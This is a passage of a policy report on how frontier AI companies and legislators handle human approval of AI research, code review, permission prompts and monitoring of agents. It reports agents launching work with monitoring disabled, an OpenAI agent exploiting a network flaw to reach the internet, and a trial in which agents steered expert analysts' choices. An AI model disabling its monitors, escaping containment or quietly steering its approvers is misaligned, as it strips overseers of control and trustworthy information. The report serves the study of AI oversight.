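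The written rules for training are less extensive. Anthropic's two approvers decide on "development plans" that follow from a Risk Report, but Anthropic does not require a separate signature for each large run. Google DeepMind's reviews come before deployment rather than before training. OpenAI has gone furthest, with the safety cases and individual vetoes that it was introducing in September, but it stated that requirement for reinforcement learning runs, not for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Pretraining also takes a great deal of computing power and is much of what people mean by a large training run.

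Pistillo and colleagues found that senior staff still make these decisions in practice. But a company can drop a practice with less public notice than a rule. If Anthropic's board removed the requirement that the chief executive approve Risk Reports, the company would have to publish the new policy and record the change. No published text would need to change if the person who usually approves pretraining runs began letting an agent do it.

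A rule about large training runs may also cover less and less of the progress. In 2025, OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and it built automated tests to keep up. If a company gains a lot from small updates, requiring approval for its largest runs slows it less than the calculated delay to a single large run would suggest.

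### Relaxing the monitoring of agents

A decision to weaken monitoring can matter as much as a decision about a training run, because people rely on the monitors when they approve everything else. Anthropic's policy mainly requires the company to report such a decision. The company commits to keeping its safeguards as the latest Risk Report described them, or else to tracking noteworthy changes and disclosing them, usually in the next report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. An engineer who wants to exempt some agents from monitoring for a week would have to leave a record, but this policy does not require anyone in particular to agree first.

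According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce in the research and internal stages. But agents have already bypassed such monitoring without asking anyone. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of agents that launched work with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic's acknowledgement that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring. A rule that only people may decide to turn off monitoring would need a technical lock to enforce it, because otherwise an agent could turn it off itself.

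Companies have been more willing to remove people from decisions to stop an agent than from decisions to start one. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run still took two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops the work automatically when it detects that a contained model has reached the internet, and a central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

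People are still responsible for restarting work after a stop. After the September incident, OpenAI kept training and evaluation of its most capable models on hold until 1 October. Most of those eleven days presumably went to finding the cause and adding two new layers of isolation, not to waiting for approval. Even if a company automates every stop, it can still lose far more time to the restart than to any routine approval.

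### Decisions that companies have not yet named

According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic raised the idea of requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" in an amended registration statement filed in November 2026. Companies file these statements with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The wording does not commit Anthropic to anything, because the company is only considering the idea and has not named the decisions.

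According to the same filing, Anthropic might soon meet its policy's definition of a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of progress. AI progress would have to be at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period it has observed without such help. It would also have to be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling. Anthropic's planned measures for that point include keeping logs of all critical development work, using AI to search them for threats, and testing its models' alignment systematically. If it also redacts important parts of a Risk Report, at least one outside reviewer has to see the fuller version and publish comments, normally within 30 days. Those comments could embarrass the company, but the reviewer can't veto its plans. None of these measures reserves a further decision for people,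 so reserving the unnamed "certain decisions" would go beyond them.

Pistillo and colleagues offer a list of decisions that could fill the gap. It includes approving a costly pretraining run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model internally or externally, weakening oversight of agents, and basing further development on a checkpoint (a version of a model saved partway through training). It also includes pausing work on safety grounds and retiring or replacing models. Elsewhere they add shutting down agents and training runs.

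The items on this list would slow research by very different amounts. If a company starts two large runs a year and each waits three days for approval, the waiting adds up to six days. If it also scales up one experiment a week and each waits half a day, that adds 26 days, though other experiments could run in the meantime. If a company adopted the whole list, most of the delay would probably come from the smaller, more frequent decisions, where a mistake does the least harm.

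Pistillo and colleagues do not demand that companies adopt it, but they want each company to disclose which decisions it reserves for people, how it ensures that those people exercise real judgment, and any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. They suggest that a US government centre for AI standards draw up a common list, because companies now report on these matters irregularly and by their own measures. Disclosure would at least show whether two companies that promise "human approval" mean the same thing by it.

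*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. This would help prevent agents from going ahead without a required approval, but a code of conduct for models does not settle which manager has to sign. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

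### State laws in the US

Three US states have laws aimed at the largest developers: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315.

| Law | In effect | Main duties | Must a person approve AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No |
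| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |

California law comes closest to protecting human approval steps, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company committed in its framework to having its chief scientist approve every large training run, then let an AI agent approve one instead, the state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The act also covers the research stage. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally escapes oversight. But the company chooses who reviews the assessments,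 and the act does not exclude an AI reviewer.

A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The approval steps may also be in a different document. Anthropic says it meets the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also separate from its *Preparedness Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. If only the voluntary document requires a signature, California may have no direct way to enforce it. The state could still act against a materially misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, but that is harder to prove than a missing signature.

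*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers required companies to have such frameworks but left most of the content to them. This was probably the quickest way to pass anything, but it means that human approval is only as strong in law as each company chose to make it in its own framework.

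The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. This is closer to a named approver than most provisions in the state laws, though a person can be responsible for compliance without approving any particular run. Lawmakers later agreed to align much of the act with California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) lists two duties, publishing a framework and reporting incidents.

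The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor who compared a company's conduct with its framework could discover that a required approval had never happened, but the audit would not check for approval steps that the framework left out.

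California may soon require companies to report how much of their AI research is done by AI. Its Government Operations Agency recommended this in November 2026, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Anthropic already publishes such figures voluntarily. The requirement would let lawmakers see how quickly human involvement was declining, but it would not oblige companies to keep people involved.

### The European Union's AI Act

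Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight, but it hardly applies to AI research. It requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can understand their output, override it and stop the system. The high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not building better AI. Even for these uses, a person generally has to be able to intervene but does not have to approve each action.

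The exception covers systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match from such a system, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm it separately. Member states may relax this for police and border authorities. The rule shows that legislators can define a duty of human approval fairly precisely when they want to, in this case by specifying how many people must agree and what qualifies them.

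The act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing or development done before a system reaches the market or enters service. A company that puts a model into service for its own use might lose the second exemption. Even then, Article 14 would not cover the model's work on its successor, because the act does not class AI research as a high-risk use.

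The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with other parts of the act, covers more of the development process. Signatories commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its most serious risks acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks within the company. They must therefore decide whether the risks are acceptable, but they have considerable freedom over how they do so.

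### Federal proposals

Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them.

Several bills would let officials block a model rather than require their approval, so a company could proceed without waiting unless an official intervened. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would let the Secretary of Commerce use emergency powers, and Pistillo and colleagues point to a similar power for the Secretary of Homeland Security in the AI Kill Switch Act. Such powers depend on officials noticing the danger in time, which is harder when agents do in days what once took months.

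Only the MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would give the approval, so the company could not drop the step or speed it up. This would be the strictest approval requirement in American AI law. But it applies only to release, and a company waiting for permission to sell a model could presumably keep using it to build the next one. A short approval step before internal use might therefore affect the speed of research more than a long one before release.

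The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would directly address the pace of research, regardless of who approved each step. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long delay because the companies expect to hand over all of their AI research to AI systems in 2027 to 2028, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

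### Why a company may want someone to answer for a decision

A company may want a named approver even where no rule requires one, because courts hold people and companies responsible, not AI. In a small 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a bereaved passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong advice about a refund. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. In California, since January 2026, defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

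The company is liable whether or not anyone signed, but a signature helps show that it took care. Negligence cases are often about whether the precautions were reasonable, and a record that a qualified person read the evidence and was free to refuse is a good defense. Approval by an AI reviewer might one day be as good a defense, if such reviewers prove more reliable than people and courts accept them. Until then, a cautious lawyer would not want to be the first to rely on that defense for a frontier model.

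Directors also have their own legal reasons to keep human approval. Courts in Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks central to their business. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. Directors who let AI agents authorise their company's most dangerous actions would want to be able to show that they were still monitoring the risks.

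Securities law creates a similar incentive now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares. Directors, and the officers who sign a registration statement, can be personally liable if it contains a material falsehood. They have a defence if they investigated reasonably and believed the contents were true. An executive would struggle to use that defence for statements about the company's safety decisions if no person at the company had examined those decisions.

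These incentives are strongest at release and much weaker during research, because people sue after someone has been harmed. A released model can harm many outsiders, but a training run that only produces a more capable model usually leaves nobody with a claim. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that research can harm outsiders too, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Even so, liability gives a company little reason to slow down a run whose danger lies in what later models might do. It also works poorly against catastrophes, which could cost far more than any company could pay.

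Liability also doesn't require the approver to take long. It gives a company reason to have a responsible person and good records, and the company can have both even if an executive signs within the hour.

### The Beijing statement and the meaning of approval

Scientists have proposed a much broader requirement than any company or legislature has adopted. In March 2024, researchers from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several non-binding red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". This includes creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, so it covers an AI company's agents when they build the next model.

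The word "assistance" makes this line stricter than a requirement for human sign-off. If agents did all the research, the company would cross the line even if an executive approved every training run, because approval alone is not assistance. Anthropic had arguably not crossed it in August 2026, because people still supervised or took part in every area the company measured.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, object that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. They are right, and the criteria are unclear enough to make the rule meaningless. A chief executive could give explicit human approval by signing once a year for everything the agents will do in the next twelve months. If the agents waited three days for that signature, research would lose less than 1% of its time. A company could also satisfy the rule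 by requiring a signature for every experiment, which might bring automated research close to a standstill.

Clymer and colleagues leave the definition open, but they recommend four safeguards for when agents do much of AI development. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, even after automating the work. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. They should also quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks and protect their most important software from theft.

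The first of these replaces a requirement that a person sign with a requirement about what people at the company know. Knowledge is harder to fake than a signature, but it is also harder for an inspector to check, and requiring it could slow research more because understanding takes longer than signing. The second raises the problem of approval again, because nobody can recognise an unauthorised training run without knowing who had the right to authorise it.

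Existing rules contain parts of a better definition of meaningful approval. OpenAI's safety cases come with a written dissent and several possible vetoes, and the EU's rule on biometric matches requires two qualified people to judge separately. A legislature could combine these into a test of approval for large training runs. It would then have to decide how small a run, or how minor an update, must be to go ahead without approval.

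## How code review and agent permissions passed from people to AI

Company rules and laws on human approval mostly cover rare decisions, such as releasing a model. People in AI research also used to approve many small things every day, such as code changes and an agent's individual actions, and AI has taken over much of that work.

### Code review at Anthropic

In ordinary software work, an engineer who wants to change the company's code submits the change to a colleague. The colleague looks for bugs, checks that other engineers can understand the code, and approves the change or sends it back. Only approved changes are merged into the shared codebase.

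Human code review works as long as people write code about as fast as others can read it. Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025, when the company launched an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic, and by November more than 90%.

The May figure is probably too low, because Anthropic counted only the lines it could trace to Claude and its tracing has gaps. Some of the remaining lines came from programs that generate code automatically, so no person typed those either. If Anthropic counted the same way in November, the maximum share of new code that people could have typed fell from a fifth to a tenth in half a year.

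The amount of code also grew. Engineers at Anthropic merged about the same number of lines per day from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Someone who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would have needed a full working day to read eight times as much with the same care, and the queue formula suggests that long delays could start well before reading filled the day.

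Anthropic found that human code review had become a new bottleneck and added an automated reviewer, a version of Claude that looks for bugs, security flaws and other defects. The company still describes its engineers as directing and reviewing what Claude writes, but their review may be getting weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic warned in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

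### What the automated reviewer can catch

Anthropic also ran the automated reviewer on past changes to its code. The reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, before they reached users.

This is a respectable result, since skilled engineers had written that code and the company's normal process had let the bugs through. But it doesn't show that Claude reviews code better than people do, because the test included only bugs that people had missed. The test didn't measure how many bugs people catch that Claude would have missed.

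The choice of cases can reverse the result of such a comparison. Anthropic's best model succeeded at choosing the next research step 64% of the time when tested on moments where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' ideas were better than the researcher's only about 20% of the time.

The one-third figure calls for caution for other reasons too. People wrote the code in the test, but Claude writes most of the code the reviewer reads now, and a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it would make itself. Pistillo and colleagues mention such shared blind spots as a known risk of using AI to monitor AI. The test also concerned a consumer product, where users soon notice a serious bug, whereas a bug in the code that trains or tests a model could distort results for months before anyone noticed. Finally, Anthropic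 did not publish alongside the result how many good changes Claude would have held up. That number matters because a reviewer that flagged every change would catch every bug.

### Code output and research speed

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

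Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity would probably less than double, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of very low-value code. But in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

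METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best outside estimate of how much Anthropic's AI progress has sped up. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data, test scores of unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

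AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a little too broad, because progress may be faster on well-specified tasks than on vaguer ones. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

Still, the estimate fits what Anthropic had said before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, it has made research about 1.8 times as fast.

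Amdahl's law shows how an eightfold gain in coding speed can coexist with a modest gain overall, and it gives a rough idea of how much of the work has not sped up. If coding really became eight times faster, research as a whole became twice as fast, and everything else kept its old pace, then everything else took about 43% of the original time. That figure is not an estimate of the human share, because much of that time was presumably spent waiting for experiments.

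### Permission for single actions

A permission prompt stops an agent before it acts, whereas code review checks what it has already written. An agent that can edit files and run commands can also delete the wrong folder or send private data to the wrong place, and some of these mistakes cannot be undone. Coding agents therefore asked their users before doing anything that might cause harm. Users could answer in a few seconds, but the agent had to wait until they noticed the request.

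Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they were careless, since most of what a coding agent does is harmless and a careful person would approve it too. But 100 requests are a lot of interruptions to prevent 7 actions, and people may have refused many of those 7 only because they wanted something done differently.

Asking a person each time also becomes impractical when there are many agents. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. If each agent had asked for permission once every ten minutes, each of the company's roughly 3,500 employees would have received about 50 requests an hour, day and night.

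Agents were already working for longer between human inputs. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Code completed about 20 actions before needing a person, up from about 10 six months earlier. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that its median stretch of work without human intervention stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

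Both companies then offered to replace the person with an AI that checks the agent's proposed actions and can block them. Anthropic described "auto mode" for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI described "auto-review" for its coding agent, Codex, in April. Pistillo and colleagues point out that such checks stop only what someone has defined as risky, and that users can change the categories and add exceptions. OpenAI cautions against treating its check as a guarantee of security.

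The agent still needs permission, but an AI reviewer now decides whether to grant it. The change is easy to miss because the company can still truthfully say that something reviews the agent's risky actions. Customers also use these tools, so we can't tell from the dates how much of the companies' own research relies on automatic approval.

It is also unclear whether the AI reviews better than people did. Apollo Research has tested both systems by planting failures of varying severity in records of real agent sessions and measuring what the AI missed. A fair comparison would show the same records to the people who used to answer the prompts, at the end of a long day and with several other agents waiting.

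### Why idle agents do not mean slow research

Agents still wait for people, even with automatic approval. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, and they call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from an employee's description of managing agents.

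It is tempting to conclude that research would go five times faster if agents never had to wait. But the share of idle time depends heavily on how many sessions each person keeps open. Suppose that an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of a person's attention before it can continue. The person deals with the agents in turn:

| Sessions open | Share of time each agent waits | Pieces of agent work per hour |
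|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 33% | 10 |
| 5 | 60% | 10 |
| 10 | 80% | 10 |

With three sessions open, the person is already busy all the time. Opening seven more raises the agents' idle share from 33% to 80% but produces no more work. The extra sessions do no harm, since an idle agent costs little. A company could reduce idle time by telling people to close sessions, but its research would go no faster.

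In the same example, if the person needed only 3 minutes per request, ten sessions would produce 20 pieces of work an hour instead of 10. If the agents needed no attention at all, they would produce 50. That would be a fivefold increase in the agents' working time. Whether research would speed up as much depends on the quality of the extra work and on whether there are enough chips to run the experiments it requires. Anthropic says its employees already have far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

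Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, makes the related criticism that the study treats keeping agents busy as a challenge without discussing whether it matters to the business. Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software systems, draws on a field of safety research which holds that automation changes people's work instead of simply reducing it. That seems to be happening at Anthropic, where employees now devote 22% of their interactive Claude sessions to managing agents, up from 10%. Technical staff who don't supervise anyone spend 16% more time in meetings than a year ago, which Quiroz-Gutierrez takes as a sign that people are doing more coordination and decision-making.

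Removing every permission prompt would remove only part of the time agents spend waiting for people, because they also wait for answers, corrections and new tasks. That part might be small, since people can answer a prompt faster than they can think of a new task.

Finally, many agents run without waiting for a person. By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed in interactive sessions worked six times as many hours as the employees did. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a report by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, notes that this figure leaves out groups of agents that run fully autonomously. We can learn little from the idle share about those agents, which may account for a growing part of the research.

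### Who reads flagged activity

Code reviewers mainly check whether a change works, while safety reviewers check whether an agent has done something it shouldn't have, such as using access nobody granted it, even if its code is good. AI now does nearly all the reading for both kinds of review.

At Anthropic, AI monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, the records of what agents did. Other AI systems filter and summarise the roughly 100,000 flags a week, and people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or about one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most one in a million.

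Between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions went to human review, according to an estimate based on the company's own reporting. That is at least ten times the share at Anthropic, but the two figures are not quite comparable because they come from different times and cover different kinds of work. At both companies, the AI that selects cases for review largely determines what people see.

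A low share isn't necessarily bad. Most transcripts are presumably harmless, and reviewers would probably learn less from a random sample of a few thousand than from 50 well-chosen ones. AI monitors have also added oversight, because they read material that people never read. Chan and colleagues point out that companies can monitor agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable with human staff. But oversight may not have grown as fast as the need for it. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. They note that agents can widen this gap by producing more experiments, code and decisions than people can review.

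The small number of human readers matters most in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need 100 weeks to read them all, and misaligned agents could meanwhile do more damage and trigger more flags. The example is somewhat artificial, since Anthropic's monitors normally raise 5,000 flags in eight hours and automatic filters handle nearly all of them. A backlog would arise only if the filters couldn't settle the cases or nobody trusted them to. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, though perhaps not fast enough.

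Slow safety review does not delay research the way slow code review does. An agent's change has to wait for the code reviewer, but the agent usually keeps working while its flagged transcript waits to be read. Anthropic says that people almost always review transcripts within a week of the agent producing them, and within a few days when a model is newly in use, but an agent can do a great deal in a week. A company notices a code review backlog because its projects are late, but it may not notice a safety review backlog until something goes wrong, so it has much less commercial reason to hire more safety reviewers.

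The AI part of the process has had more testing than the human part. Anthropic acknowledges it did not extensively evaluate the repeated AI summaries or the human review that follows them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

### Whether AI was better or people were too slow

Both reasons seem to have played a part in code review. People could not keep up with Claude's output, and the automated reviewer caught bugs they had missed. Anthropic has published no evidence that the reviewer is better than a careful engineer with enough time. But it didn't need that evidence to justify adding the reviewer, because once there is too much code for people to read carefully, the realistic alternative is a rushed human review.

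Permission prompts are a clearer case for automation. People approved almost everything, and each request stopped the agent, so automatic approval could save a lot of time even if the AI was no better at spotting danger. An AI that was somewhat worse than an attentive person might still have been better than a tired person. In safety review, Anthropic's staff could not read tens of millions of transcripts a week, however skilled they were.

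In late 2025, Anthropic's engineers were already merging much more code written by Claude, although many staff thought it was still worse than human code. By mid-2026, many thought the two were about equal. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in about 26% of sessions in late 2025 and 76% in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. Letting Claude write code early was less risky because people still reviewed it. When a company also hands over the review to AI, fewer checks remain to catch mistakes.

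Human decisions can also disappear without anyone removing an approval step. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, so at least 64% was at the lower level, where AI does large pieces and people make the decisions in between and put the pieces together. As that work moves up, people stop making those decisions, though they still approve the final output. Averages can also hide differences between lines of research. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI might already lead every task in some of them while people remain involved in most of the work overall.

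Approval of large training runs may not pass to AI in the same way, since those runs are few and a mistake in one could be very serious. But the executives who approve a run can't inspect everything themselves. They depend on code that AI mostly wrote and checked, and on safety reports that AI systems have filtered, so handing over the smaller steps has already changed what their approval is based on.

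## When a person approves without judging

An executive who approves a training run on the basis of reports that AI wrote and filtered has the right to refuse it, but may not know of any reason to. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over a decision "real authority". Real authority goes to whoever has the information, so it can pass from a person to an AI without anyone changing the rule that gives the person formal authority.

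### Why a sensible manager stops checking

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager and a subordinate choose among several projects. Some are so bad that a person who knew nothing about the projects would rather do none than pick one at random. Both try to find out what the projects are worth. The manager succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

A manager who succeeds picks the project they like best, which is worth B to them. A manager who fails can only accept or reject the subordinate's proposal. On average the proposal is worth αB to the manager, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. That is better than nothing, so the manager approves it. Before the cost of the effort, the manager can expect to gain

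E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Now suppose an AI agent takes the subordinate's place and always knows what the projects are worth. If the manager fully investigates one proposal in ten, the agent's choice stands in the other nine, even though the company's records show ten human approvals.

According to the formula, the manager gains (1 − αe)B from knowing the facts. If α is 0.9, that gain is 0.55B when the agent finds a good project half the time (e = 0.5), but only 0.1B when the agent always finds one (e = 1). A manager therefore has less reason to check as the agent improves, and may stop checking for this reason rather than out of laziness.

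This goes wrong when the manager overestimates α. If α is actually 0.5, checking is worth 0.5B, five times as much as the manager thinks. AI companies can't yet measure α well, since standard alignment tests have failed to detect models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency both give subordinates more real authority, and automated research produces plenty of both. They also gave managers a reason to hold back, since subordinates who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. An AI agent presumably doesn't lose motivation this way, so a company could check its agents much more closely than its staff without reducing the agents' effort.

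*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that whoever controls which options and evidence people see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. It counts human approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation in practice. An executive with a veto may be able to do only the last of these.

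### The Anthropic trial

People who work alongside an agent should know more about its choices than an executive who sees only the finished proposal. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested whether such people keep real authority. In their randomised trial, published by Anthropic in October 2026, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a task in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. All of them had passed a test of the subject and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a sensational but detailed account on a Chinese news site.

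The analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service for its members. The board wanted to keep the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity. To reach a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. Turner (2026) sets out the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Any one of these choices could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

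For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing or hiding data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts ended up favouring the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time expected if the agent had no influence.

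| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes before and after enrolment, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

In the main estimate, having an agent that favoured an option, rather than one that favoured the alternative, raised the share of analysts who chose that option by 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

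KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes 38 cases in which an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. The analyst switched sides in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, and in 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's different advice on two of the choices in a single line. Usually the analyst had no view to change, and in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

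The agent's lean had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% figure, though it is what one would expect if the earlier choices largely settled the estimate.

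When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as those who had resisted at least once. Six guessed that the study was about AI influence, according to a November 2026 report by Thai PBS, Thailand's public broadcaster, but nobody suspected the coin flips.

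### How much the trial says about approvals

The analysts did nothing wrong by agreeing with the agent, because both options were reasonable. Someone with no strong view loses little by taking good advice, and might resist more if the advice were bad or the stakes were as high as in a large training run. The trial therefore shows that experts' agreement is very weak evidence of what they would have chosen without the agent, not that they approve flawed work.

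The study also had only one task, used synthetic data, and recruited analysts who knew the methods but not the field. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had already started. They also told the agent to take sides, which a normal agent would not always do. But normal agents are not neutral either. When the agent was not told to take a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs.

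Having several approvers may add little protection if they all rely on the same AI-written summary. If three people each independently miss a serious flaw 20% of the time, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all form their view from the same model's summary, all three may miss it nearly 20% of the time. OpenAI's rule that any one of several senior leaders can veto a training run is a much stronger safeguard if those leaders do not all read the same AI-written account.

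Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The group without AI is tiny, and according to 凤凰网 its members chose to work that way, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, taking the agent away would be a poor way to protect human judgement if people then got the answer wrong.

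### Automation bias

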